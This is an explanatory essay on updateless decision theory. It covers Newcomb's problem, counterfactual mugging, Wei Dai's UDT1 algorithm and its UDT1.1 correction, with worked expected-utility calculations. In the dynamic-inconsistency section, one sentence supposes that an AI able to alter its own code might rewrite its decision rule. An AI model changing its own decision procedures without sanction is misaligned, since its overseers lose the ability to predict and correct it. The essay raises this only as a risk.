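# Updateless decision theory: what it is and why it is classed as a technical rather than a philosophical contribution

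## The choice problems that led to the theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) holds that an agent should follow the policy that is best according to its prior beliefs, even if a different act looks best after an observation has changed those beliefs. Wei Dai set it out as the specification of a computer program in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), posted on the online forum LessWrong. The question is whether this makes UDT a technical contribution, meaning a result definite enough for others to implement, find a fault in or prove things about, or a philosophical one, meaning a thesis about what it is rational to do.

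### Expected utility and the two standard theories

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. In the problems below, one dollar counts as one unit of utility. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a bet on a fair coin that wins $10 on heads and loses $4 on tails has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.

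An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before taking an observation into account, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. To get the posterior by Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how likely that possibility made the observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. An agent that sees a fair coin land tails moves from 0.5 on each side to 1 on tails and 0 on heads. Much of the dispute over UDT is about whether the agent should then disregard heads when it chooses what to do.

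A policy assigns an action to every possible observation, such as "on heads do this, on tails do that". An agent with two possible observations and two possible actions for each has four policies to choose from.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both tell an agent to maximise expected utility, and they differ over which probabilities belong in the average. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, treats them as one calculation with one term changed. With the agent's observation written in, the value of an act under EDT is

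EDT(a) = Σₒ P(o | a, x) · U(o, a)

and under CDT it is

CDT(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(a), x) · U(o, a)

Here a is one of the available acts, x is what the agent has observed, and o is a possible outcome. Σₒ is a sum over all the outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. U(o, a) is the utility of outcome o when the agent performs a. P(o | a, x) is the ordinary conditional probability of o given a and x, which is the probability of o and a together divided by the probability of a, both given x. The agent performs the act with the highest total.

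The term do(a) marks the act as an intervention from outside. In a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, a CDT agent deletes every arrow leading into its own act before it calculates the probabilities. It therefore counts what the act would cause but ignores what the act merely reveals about its own causes. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, puts the two rules into English. An evidential agent does what it would be glad to learn it had done, while a causal agent does what it expects to have a good physical effect. Both formulas contain x, so both agents calculate with their posterior.

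### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that divided the two theories, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record of forecasting people's choices sets out two boxes, and an agent may take either box B alone or both boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. Nothing can change the contents once the agent chooses.

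Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set the predictor's accuracy at 99%. For an EDT agent, the act of taking box B alone is strong evidence that the box is full:

Box B alone: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

So the EDT agent takes one box. At these stakes, it would do the same with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

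A CDT agent cuts the link between its act and whatever the predictor read in it beforehand. Let q be the probability, in the agent's judgement, that box B is full. The act cannot change the contents, so the same q appears in both lines:

Box B alone: q × 1,000,000

Both boxes: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever q is. But the predictor foresees this reasoning too, so the CDT agent typically goes home with $1,000 and the EDT agent with $1,000,000. Causal theorists still defend taking both boxes. They argue that the predictor has decided to pay people for being irrational, much as an eccentric might pay people to believe that the sky is green, and that the size of the payment doesn't show which choice was rational.

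EDT also has a problem case. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes its carriers prone to fatal throat abscesses and also fond of chewing gum. Chewing gum reduces the risk of death, from 99% to 89% among carriers and from 11% to 8% among everyone else. But because most chewers carry the gene, chewing is evidence of a higher risk of death, so an EDT agent that reasons in the simple way above gives up gum that would have helped it. A CDT agent chews. Some evidential theorists reply with the tickle defence, which holds that an EDT agent would chew too, but Yudkowsky notes that its proponents believe the same defence leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

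### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted to LessWrong on 19 March 2009, describes a problem in which CDT and EDT agents both miss out on a favorable bet. A predictor called Omega, which the agent knows to be completely honest, says that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have predicted whether the agent would pay on tails, and given the agent $10,000 if so and nothing if not.

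Nesov rules out the easy ways around the problem. The agent did not know about the game before the toss, so it could not commit in advance. It will never meet Omega again. No other copy of the agent collects the prize in a parallel world either, because Nesov adds that the coin comes up the same way in practically all the worlds that might exist under quantum mechanics.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950 dollars, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. But the agent has to answer after the toss, when x in the formulas is "tails". A CDT agent then refuses, because the only effect of paying is to lose $100.

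The EDT agent's refusal is more surprising, because in Newcomb's problem it gave up a sure $1,000 on the strength of a correlation. Its payment here is again excellent evidence about what Omega would forecast. In Newcomb's problem, however, the forecast settles what is in a box on the table. In Nesov's problem the forecast settles something only if the coin landed heads, and the posterior probability of heads is zero:

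Pay: 1 × (−100) + 0 × 10,000 = −100

Refuse: 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 0

However reliable Omega is, the $10,000 has no weight in the sum, so an agent using either formula refuses to pay, while a UDT agent pays. If refusing is a mistake, it comes from conditioning on the observation x, which both formulas do, so a better account of causes or evidence would not by itself fix it.

Either of two changes to the problem would lead the older theories to recommend paying. The first is to repeat the game, so that an agent could pay now to improve its chance of getting $10,000 in the next round. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, that seems to be enough for CDT. Nesov's version rules this out by making the offer only once. The second is to change the agent's beliefs about where it is. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) acknowledges that CDT and EDT agents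 can reach the same answer as a UDT agent if Omega makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent and the agent thinks it might be that copy. If the copy cares about the original's money, paying is better whenever the probability of being the copy exceeds 1 in 101. The usual statement of the problem assumes that the agent gives this possibility no weight.

### Dynamic inconsistency

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would commit in advance, if it could, to a choice that it will not make when the time comes. Economists know this pattern from studies of impatience. Someone may value $100 in a week exactly as much as $200 in two weeks, but clearly prefer the $200 when both payments are a further year away. As the year passes, the preference for waiting fades. This person's valuation of the rewards changes over time, whereas in counterfactual mugging the agent values money the same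 way throughout and only its information changes.

Nesov describes a commitment in which the agent, before the toss, signs a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if Omega asks for $100 and does not get it. Refusing then costs $1,000 and paying costs $100, so any of these agents pays. A CDT or EDT agent that heard of the game early enough would pay up to $4,950 for such a contract, because without it the agent would later follow its own rule and refuse Omega's request.

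For a CDT agent, "early enough" means before Omega examines the agent to forecast its behaviour, for instance by taking a detailed scan. A commitment made before the scan helps cause the forecast, so the CDT agent counts the $10,000 among its effects. A commitment made after the scan cannot affect the forecast. Even if nobody has yet seen the coin, committing to pay then changes the CDT agent's expected winnings by 0.5 × (−100) = −50, whatever Omega has forecast, so the agent declines. An EDT agent will commit either before or after the scan, because a commitment is equally good evidence of a favourable forecast at both times. It becomes unwilling to commit only when it learns that the coin fell tails.

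| When the agent may commit | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before Omega examines it | Commits to pay | Commits to pay |
| After the examination, before it learns the result | Declines | Commits to pay |
| After it learns that the coin fell tails | Refuses | Refuses |

*Updateless Decision Theory* notes in a footnote that the EDT column assumes that the agent regards its choice as correlated with Omega's simulation. The standard set-up includes this assumption, but nothing in EDT guarantees it.

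Causal theorists can deny that their agent is inconsistent. Yudkowsky gives their argument for Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent would likewise bind itself to take one box if it could do so before the forecast. Unlike a person with shifting tastes, who binds himself because he distrusts his later self, the CDT agent binds itself because an early commitment causes the predictor to fill the box and a late decision does not. Since the two choices have different effects, it is reasonable to rank them differently. Yudkowsky responds with a test based only on results. If agents who commit early and agents who simply take one box on the day receive the same money, he argues, then an agent that needs the commitment has a defective rule. He admits that the test needs more defence than he has given it at that point. A causal theorist has little reason to accept it, since it ignores the difference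 between causing a result and merely receiving it, on which CDT rests.

In counterfactual mugging, the causal theorists' argument defends CDT better than it defends EDT. The CDT agent changes its answer when the examination takes place, which is also when the effects of a commitment change. The EDT agent changes its answer when it learns how the coin fell, long after any influence it had over the forecast stopped varying. An evidential theorist can correctly reply that the news value of paying has changed, but it changed only because the agent updated. EDT therefore illustrates more clearly what Dai's theory is meant to remove.

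Philosophers were debating in the same year whether problems of this kind count against a decision theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had argued in 2004 that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences*, dated 20 May 2009, showed that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggested rejecting it. On LessWrong the concern was also practical, because an AI system that is dynamically inconsistent and can alter its own code has an incentive to rewrite its decision rule, which is risky.

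### From August 2009 to February 2010

Dai's readers were waiting for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had started LessWrong in February 2009, to publish the "timeless decision theory" he said he had. One reader complained beneath Dai's post that everybody was discussing that theory as though it were available. Dai explained that there seemed little hope of seeing it soon, so he had tried to combine ideas from the forum with a few of his own into a coherent alternative. He posted it on 13 August 2009, and the name "updateless decision theory" came later. The post's first worked example is counterfactual mugging with the coin reversed, so in Dai's program Omega asks for the $100 on heads.

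The ideas had been circulating for some time. The *Timeline of decision theory*, a wiki chronology that Issa Rice started, lists a March 2006 mailing-list message that Dai later described as an early form of UDT. A comment under Nesov's post traces a version of counterfactual mugging to Joshua Von Korff, whose ideas the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007.

Dai's post prompted Yudkowsky to explain his own theory. Dai asked him why he had never mentioned that it was mainly about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not computed. Yudkowsky answered on 19 August 2009 with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a quick summary of the theory, in which one chooses as though controlling the output of an abstract computation. His full paper followed in 2010.

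By then Dai had found a fault in his 2009 proposal, now called UDT1. It picks a single output for the input the program has received, and in one apparent case, choosing outputs one at a time gives a worse result than choosing them together. Dai published a corrected version, UDT1.1, on 19 February 2010 in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. (The *Timeline* gives 18 February; the forum's clock, set to universal time, had just passed midnight.) UDT1.1 picks a whole policy, which maps every possible input to an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote UDT1.1 as a formal algorithm that computes the expected utility of every such mapping before any input arrives, keeps the best one, and then uses it to look up the output for the input it receives.

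## The original algorithm of 2009

Dai starts by asking what program an AI should run. *Towards a New Decision Theory* puts the reader in the place of the AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm can read its own source code, S. It receives a string of bits, X, which contains everything the AI remembers and its sensors report. It has to produce another string of bits, Y, and the choice of Y is the decision. Answering "run S" would not help, because the question is what S should be.

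Since X includes the AI's memories as well as its latest observation, S can be a fixed function that returns the same Y whenever it receives the same X. Dai's treatment of predictors relies on the fact that if a predictor runs S on X on Monday and the AI runs S on X on Tuesday, both runs return the same Y.

### What follows from an output

Dai compares two outputs by asking what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some other string Z. He begins with abstract computations, which are programs considered as mathematical objects, apart from any machine that runs them. If a program P calls S with input X, P receives Y instead of Z, and anyone who knows P's code can work out how the rest of its run would differ. Dai calls these differences the computational consequences of Y.

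Dai discussed a simple case, Newcomb's problem, in the comments beneath his post. If the predictor works by simulation, the program that describes the game calls S twice, once inside the simulation and once when the AI chooses. Both calls have the same input, so both return the same answer. The AI therefore collects $1,000,000 if S returns "one box" and $1,000 if S returns "both boxes". The simulation runs first, but this doesn't affect the comparison. A CDT agent reaches a different answer because it treats the earlier call as beyond its influence.

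Instead of running S itself, a predictor might run a different subroutine, S′, that always gives the same output as S for the same input. A program that calls S′ may never call S, yet the output of S on X still determines how that program runs. Dai calls such effects logical consequences, and computational consequences are a special case of them. The relationship between S and S′ can also be looser. S′ might return only the first bit of S's output, which would be enough to predict the choice in Newcomb's problem if that bit stood for the number of boxes. Or it might agree with S on only some inputs.

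The wider class matters because a predictor that forecasts behaviour from a brain scan may contain no recognisable call to S. A theory that counted only direct calls would give the right answer when the predictor copies the agent's code, but could give the wrong one when an equally accurate predictor rewrites that code in another language.

### World programs and execution histories

People who build an AI usually care about money or health, not about how subroutines run. Dai connects the two by treating the physical universe as a world program that runs S as a subroutine. The execution history of a world program is the complete record of what happens as it runs. A preference for more money then becomes a preference for execution histories in which the number representing the money is larger. Dai notes that the idea extends to universes that no program could compute, but he keeps to programs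 for simplicity.

The AI may not know which program its universe corresponds to. Dai therefore builds into S a list of world programs, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, together with a utility function. This function assigns a number to each combination of histories E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, with one history for each program. In the simplest case, what the AI wants in one world does not depend on what happens in another. Its preferences then reduce to a weight for each program and a utility for each history of that program:

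U(E) = w₁ · u₁(E₁) + w₂ · u₂(E₂) + …

Here E stands for the whole combination of histories. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to one and serve as the AI's prior. Dai's general form also allows preferences that a weighted sum can't express, such as a wish that things go well in at least one of the worlds.

The prior is part of the utility function, which the programmer fixes when writing S. The algorithm receives an observation only as the input X, and it never uses X to change the prior's weights.

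Others still use the same representation. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) defines functional decision theory, a later relative of UDT, as a search through all possible policy programs for the one that gets the most utility from a given environment, which is also a program. According to the post, this notation makes logical dependence almost trivial to see, whereas probability graphs and mathematical logic make it convoluted. That is convincing for a puzzle already written as a short program with the calls to the agent visible. But the definition assumes a computable representation of the environment, and an AI in the real world would have to find such a representation and then locate itself in it.

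### The decision rule

For each possible output Y, S forms a probability distribution over the combinations of execution histories and uses it to calculate the expected utility of Y. S then returns the output with the highest expected utility. Each Y has its own probability distribution, which Dai indicated with a subscript in his formula. One reader could not see how Y entered the formula, because the probability and the utility both appeared to depend only on the histories.

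McAllister makes this dependence explicit in his restatement of UDT1. To specify a UDT1 algorithm in his notation, one has to supply:

- a list of programs P₁, P₂ and so on;
- a set of inputs that the algorithm might receive, and a set of outputs that it might return;
- for each program, the set of execution histories that it might produce, as far as the algorithm or its writers know;
- a utility function U, which gives a number U(E) for each combination of histories E;
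- a "mathematical intuition" M, which gives the probability M(X, Y, E) that the programs would have the histories in E if the algorithm returned Y on input X.

For any particular X and Y, the values of M are never negative and add up to one. When the algorithm receives X, it calculates

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

for every possible Y, where Σ_E is a sum over all the combinations of histories. It then returns the output Y* for which EU_X(Y*) is highest.

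Unlike CDT and EDT, the algorithm does not condition on the observation X. In McAllister's formula, X is part of the supposition "if the algorithm returned Y on input X", so it only identifies which of the algorithm's outputs is being considered.

According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, Dai's theory treats consequences as EDT does, but the formula itself doesn't require this. Any function that takes X, Y and E and returns suitable probabilities can serve as M, including one that follows CDT and gives an output no influence over earlier predictions.

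McAllister believes that Dai generally assumes that M has complete access to the source code of the world programs. The formalism doesn't require this, because it uses only the probabilities and Dai does not explain how M arrives at them. UDT1 is therefore an exact rule that leaves the source of its probabilities unspecified. For simplicity, Dai presents it as an exhaustive search, but expects a real AI to use something cleverer, since an output of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values. An infinite list of programs would also need more careful mathematics than a plain sum, because there could be too many combinations of histories to list. Dai's two worked examples need only finite lists.

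### Counterfactual mugging as a program

In Dai's first example, counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for the $100 on heads and pays any prize on tails. The AI starts with $100. Dai wrote the world program in the language Python, and in outline it runs as follows:

```
P(coin):
    balance starts at 100
    on heads:
        if S("heads") is "give $100", subtract 100
    on tails:
        if Omega_Predict(S, "heads") is "give $100", add 10000
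```

The function Omega_Predict, whose code Dai omits, predicts what S returns on the input "heads". The AI values its final balance in dollars and gives P("heads") and P("tails") a weight of 0.5 each.

Suppose that the forecast is always right and that S has received the input "heads". If S returns "give $100", the balance is 0 after heads and 10,100 after tails. If S refuses, the balance is 100 either way. The expected utilities are

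Pay: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050

Refuse: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

So S pays. The difference of 4,950 is the value that the policy of paying had before the toss.

An agent that updated on "heads" would give P("tails") a weight of zero and refuse to pay. Dai lets S ignore a world program only if the program never calls S with the input X and is also logically independent of what S returns on X. P("tails") is not independent in this way, because its final balance depends on the output of Omega_Predict, which depends on what S returns on "heads". S therefore has to include P("tails") in its calculation even though its input shows that the coin landed heads.

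Now suppose that Omega's forecast is right with probability q, whether the AI pays or refuses. Omega_Predict is still a definite function with a definite output, so q describes the AI's uncertainty about the result of a computation. In McAllister's notation this uncertainty belongs to M, while the even odds of the coin belong to U. Each output now has two possible combinations of histories:

| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Utility U | Probability M |
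|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 | q |
| Give $100 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 1 − q |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 | q |
| Refuse | 100 | 10,100 | 5,100 | 1 − q |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results for each output gives

Pay: 5,050q + 50(1 − q) = 50 + 5,000q

Refuse: 100q + 5,100(1 − q) = 5,100 − 5,000q

Paying is better when 10,000q exceeds 5,050, which means q must exceed 0.505. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, paying is worth 5,000 and refusing is worth 150. If it guesses at random, refusing is better by 50.

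Dai says that S pays if choosing to pay makes a favourable forecast sufficiently more likely, but he does not calculate the threshold. At these stakes it is one percentage point. Paying costs $100 in a world with a weight of 0.5, which is a loss of 50 in expected utility. Raising the chance of a favourable forecast by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000, which is also 50.

Whether UDT1 pays therefore depends on its mathematical intuition, M, as well as on the absence of updating. If M represented Omega's forecast as already settled and unaffected by what S returns, S would refuse to pay, just as a CDT agent declines to commit itself once Omega has examined it.

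### Bayesian predictions without an updating step

Dai's second example, adapted from an earlier post by Yudkowsky, shows how an agent that never revises its prior can still learn. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. A program draws them one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw, the AI sees the colours drawn so far and gives a probability that the next ball is red. Its score for that draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears, so a probability of 0.5 scores −1 and a probability of 0.25 scores −2. The AI aims to maximise its average total score.

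Dai represents chance by running the same program with different numbers. The world program P(n) uses n to determine the order of the balls, and the numbers from 1 to 10! (3,628,800) cover every possible order once. Each order counts as a separate world with the same weight. The input X is the list of colours drawn so far, and the output Y is a prediction, p.

Suppose that the first two balls are red. There are 806,400 orders that begin this way, and only these worlds call S with the input "red, red". The third ball is red in 302,400 of them and white in 504,000. Added up over all the worlds, the score is

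302,400 × log₂(p) + 504,000 × log₂(1 − p) + C

where C collects everything that this prediction does not affect, including the scores from the 2,822,400 worlds that begin differently. The total is highest when p is 302,400 ÷ 806,400 = 0.375.

A Bayesian agent reaches the same number by discarding the worlds that begin differently, rescaling the weights of the rest, and finding that three of the eight remaining balls are red. UDT1 keeps all the worlds, but those that begin differently contribute the same amount whatever p is, so they do not affect which p is best.

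Dai printed the results of a sample run with n = 1,222,222, given here to three decimal places:

| Draw | Prediction of red | Ball | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Red | −1.000 |
| 2 | 0.444 | Red | −2.170 |
| 3 | 0.375 | White | −2.848 |
| 4 | 0.429 | White | −3.655 |
| 5 | 0.500 | Red | −4.655 |
| 6 | 0.400 | Red | −5.977 |
| 7 | 0.250 | Red | −7.977 |
| 8 | 0.000 | White | −7.977 |
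| 9 | 0.000 | White | −7.977 |
| 10 | 0.000 | White | −7.977 |

Each of the agent's predictions equals the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. The final total would be log₂(1/252), or −7.977, for any order of the balls, because the agent gives each of the 252 equally likely colour sequences a probability of 1/252.

The run does not show that a general decision algorithm would discover these predictions. Dai did not publish the version of S that produced them. He says that S should deduce that the ratio is best. Alternatively, it could randomly generate functions from histories to predictions, calculate each one's average score, and repeat this many times to find a good one. Like the later UDT1.1, this second method evaluates a complete policy at each attempt rather than a single output.

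The agreement with Bayes' rule holds more generally, whenever preferences over worlds add up in the simple way described above and the output for X matters only in worlds where S receives X. The other worlds then add the same amount to every option. Bayes' rule would divide what remains by the total weight of the worlds where S receives X, but dividing them all by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the options. Counterfactual mugging fails the second condition, because P("tails") depends on an output that S gives only on heads. UDT1 and an updating agent can disagree in such cases, though they choose alike in ordinary prediction problems.

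One reader asked what happens when an observation makes some worlds less likely without ruling any out. Dai put off answering because he was working on a new formulation after a workshop had exposed problems with the old one. The urn example suggests treating each possible result of chance as a separate world. For example, a box might be equally likely to be full or empty, with a light that correctly shows which in nine cases out of ten. This gives twenty worlds of equal weight, ten with a full box and ten with an empty one. The light signals "full" in nine of the full-box worlds and one of the empty-box worlds. When S receives the signal "full", its output matters in those ten worlds, and the box is full in nine of them. S therefore acts like a Bayesian agent that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the box being full, although each world still has a weight of one in twenty.

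### The two gaps that Dai declared

In both examples, Dai supplied two things that a real AI would have to provide for itself. He assumed that the AI could tell how its output would affect the rest of each program, and he wrote programs in which a labelled variable, such as the balance or the score, records exactly what the AI cares about. He described both as open problems in the post.

The first problem is logical uncertainty. The definition of pi determines whether its trillionth digit is even, but an AI that has not calculated the digit has to treat the answer as uncertain. Much the same applies to the behavior of a complicated world program. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it gives every logical truth a probability of one, even if nobody has worked it out. Dai simply assumed that the AI has a subroutine, the mathematical intuition module, which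 "somehow" forms beliefs about the likely consequences of each output.

A discussion beneath the post shows why he did not expect a simple replacement for this module. A reader suggested that wherever the world program depends on the agent, it should call an oracle, a sealed function guaranteed to return the agent's future output. The agent could then substitute each of its possible choices for the oracle's answer, run the program, and pick the choice with the best result. This procedure takes one box in Newcomb's problem and needs no mathematical intuition.

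The reader wanted the marks because of Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can correctly answer, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. An agent therefore has no infallible way to find predictions of itself in an arbitrary world program. Dai agreed about the theorem but objected to the marks, because an AI that met Omega in real life would have to work out for itself that the situation contained such an oracle. A programmer who marks the oracle in advance may have solved most of the problem already. Dai concluded that an AI has to use methods that are sometimes wrong and therefore needs a way to handle mathematical uncertainty. His objection also applies to his own first example, in which a human wrote the world program and named the predictor.

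The gap leaves UDT1 with very little content of its own. Unless every combination of histories has the same utility, a suitable M can make any output the best. The rule that selects the highest expected utility is exact, but one cannot use it to derive a recommendation to pay Omega, or to do anything else, until someone supplies M or at least restricts it. Dai was also unsure about the rule itself, and called its use of expected utility under mathematical uncertainty a "temporary placeholder". When Yudkowsky credited him with a reflectively consistent algorithm, meaning one that an AI would have no reason to replace with another, Dai replied that he had not found one yet because his proposal had "huge gaps that need to be filled".

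Later attempts have made M more definite but have not closed the gap. The version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) searches for proofs about what each policy would lead to, which requires a halting oracle, a device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer in every case. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds the same omission in functional decision theory. He writes that Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to suppose that a mathematical function returns something other than its actual output, but do not explain how to calculate the probability of an outcome under that supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as the main open question for their theory.

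Dai's other problem is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. His mugging program contains a variable for the AI's balance, so the AI's utility function only has to read a number. A program that simulated the universe from its physical laws would have no such variable. Its execution history might record the positions of particles or the values of a field, and the utility function would have to identify dollars or human welfare in that record. Because the AI does not know which program describes its universe, the function would have to do this for every program on the list, including those with quite different physics. Dai claims that the AI's decisions will serve its designer's preferences only if the translation is faithful, but he offers no method for producing a faithful one. In his third example, the AI has preferences over all mathematical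 structures, which he says would require solving both problems in their most general forms.

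## Choosing a whole policy instead of a single action

Dai's 2009 rule for UDT1 has S choose an output only for the input it receives. But when he explained how UDT1 would handle a sample problem, he often described S as finding the best complete function from inputs to outputs and then following it. He had assumed that the two procedures would lead to the same behaviour, since S takes account of the logical links between its own runs. His 2010 post gives a case in which they apparently lead to different behaviour.

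### Two copies that must choose differently

Omega tells an agent that it has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

Suppose that S receives the input "1". To evaluate the output A, it needs to know what S would return on "2" if it returned A on "1". Dai considers both possible answers:

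- S would return A on "2" as well. By symmetry, returning B on "1" would mean returning B on "2". Both outputs then lead to matching choices and $0.
- S would return B on "2". By symmetry, returning B on "1" would mean returning A on "2". Both outputs then appear to earn $10, so S is indifferent and might as well return A. But the copy with the number 2 reasons in the same way and also returns A, so both get $0.

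UDT1.1 compares whole policies instead, and in this problem there are four:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two rows are equally good. If S picks whichever it finds first, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

Both copies have to choose the same row. If copy 1 followed the third row and copy 2 followed the fourth, both would return A and get nothing. Copies that broke the tie by tossing separate coins would fail half the time. UDT1.1 therefore needs to search the rows in a fixed order that does not depend on the input. Identical deterministic programs automatically share an order, but two programs written separately may not, even if both implement UDT1.1 correctly.

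Some versions of UDT1 do solve this problem. The mathematical intuition M could treat the other copy's output as already settled, so that S expects B on "2" when deciding about "1", and expects A on "1" when deciding about "2". Each run then returns the output the other expects, and both copies get $10. The definition of UDT1 allows such an M, but whoever supplied it would have had to pick one of the two winning rows beforehand, and UDT1 contains no step for doing so. Several readers offered Dai their own ways to win the $10, and he answered that the problem wasn't meant to be hard. He wanted to know whether reasoning about logical correlation could find the solution without further help.

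Dai was also pessimistic about agents with different code and different preferences. Some people had hoped that such agents could reach a good and fair outcome if each pursued its own aims while accounting for its logical correlation with the others. Dai thought that if correlation can't guarantee a good outcome even for an agent and its copy, this hope may be misplaced, and the agents may need an explicit procedure for merging their preferences.

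### A wrong answer that confirms itself

UDT1 fails in Dai's example because of a tie, but it can also do badly without one, as in the coin example in *Updateless Decision Theory*. An experimenter tosses a fair coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

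Let r be the probability, in the agent's judgement, that its answer on the other side of the coin is $10, and suppose that r stays the same whichever output the agent is considering. UDT1 counts both sides of the coin, because it does not update. Its answer on heads affects the payment after heads directly and the payment after tails through the simulation. The expected utilities are

Choose $10: 0.5 × 10r + 0.5 × 10r = 10r

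Choose $20: 0.5 × 20(1 − r) + 0.5 × 20(1 − r) = 20(1 − r)

Choosing $10 is better when 10r exceeds 20 − 20r, which is when r exceeds 2/3. For example, an agent with r = 0.7 expects $7 from the lower amount and $6 from the higher one, so it asks for $10.

If the agent holds the same belief on both sides of the coin, it asks for $10 on both sides, and its belief about itself turns out to be true. Even if it is certain how it would answer on the other side, so that r = 1, it has no reason to change, because switching to $20 on one side alone would leave it with nothing. UDT1.1 compares the four policies directly. Asking for $10 on both sides is worth $10, asking for $20 on both sides is worth $20, and the two policies with different answers are worth nothing, so it asks for $20 on both sides.

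UDT1 would get this problem right if S assumed instead that its answers on heads and tails must match. It would then compare $10 on both sides with $20 on both sides and choose $20. But that assumption is one of the two that fail in the problem of the copies. To distinguish the two kinds of problem, M would have to compare combinations of outputs, which is what UDT1.1 does.

Game theory offers a more general description. *UDT1.01*, a series of posts by the pseudonymous Diffractor (2024) about making UDT computable, treats the versions of an agent in different situations as players in one large game. If the agent updated, these players would have different aims, because each would care only about its own branch. Without updating, they all have the same utility function. The opening post points out that players with the same aims can still be stuck at a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices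 that no single player can improve on alone, when a better combination exists. Choosing $10 on both sides of the coin is such an equilibrium.

Choosing one output at a time is safe when the total utility is a sum of parts that each depend on the output for only one input. The predictions in Dai's urn example have this property. The score for a prediction after "red, red" does not depend on what S predicts after "white, white", so choosing the best prediction for each input also gives the best policy. Choosing one output at a time is also safe in counterfactual mugging, because the program calls S with only one input. The fault appears when the best output for one input depends on the output for another.

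### The formulas side by side

In a shorter notation than the sums used earlier, E[U | …] stands for expected utility given whatever follows the bar. As before, a is an act and x is the agent's observation, and f is now a policy. *Updateless Decision Theory* summarises the three rules as follows:

EDT: perform the act a with the highest E[U | a, x]

UDT1: perform the act a with the highest E[U | a]

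UDT1.1: find the policy f with the highest E[U | f], then perform f(x)

On this summary, UDT1 is EDT without the observation, but this simplifies Dai's rule. The second line does not include x, so an agent that followed it literally would perform the same act whatever it saw. Suppose the agent sees how a coin has landed and wins $1 for naming the side correctly. It would give the same answer for both sides, so it would win only half the time.

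Dai's rule supposes instead that S returns Y on input X. If S returns "heads" on the input heads, it wins whenever the coin lands heads, so the rule has S name the correct side.

McAllister's formula for UDT1 also mentions X, while his formula for UDT1.1 replaces X and Y with a policy:

UDT1: EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

UDT1.1: EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

A specification of UDT1.1 must include the set of policies that the algorithm might be implementing, given its information. M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs have the histories in E if the algorithm implements f.

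Dai's version starts searching for the best policy, f*, only after it receives an input, and it doesn't use that input until the search is over. McAllister's version finds f* in advance. With the same M and the same rule for ties, both return the same outputs. An algorithm that stores f* never has to calculate an expected utility again.

With the change from M(X, Y, E) to M(f, E), M no longer has to estimate what S would return on "2" if it returned A on "1", because f specifies both outputs. But M still has to determine how f would affect everything else, including predictors that use different code, and UDT1.1, like UDT1, leaves open how to do this.

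### Policies in a causal graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws the same distinction without using programs. Its graph of Newcomb's problem has three ordinary variables: the agent's decision D, the prediction P and the utility U. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it responds to the variables that influence it. The mechanism for D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. An arrow runs from D̃ to the mechanism for P because the predictor bases its prediction on the kind of agent it faces.

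In this framework, a decision theory is defined by which variable the agent chooses and whether it conditions on its observations. An agent following EDT or CDT chooses an action, D, conditional on its observations, while an updateless agent chooses a policy, D̃, without conditioning on them.

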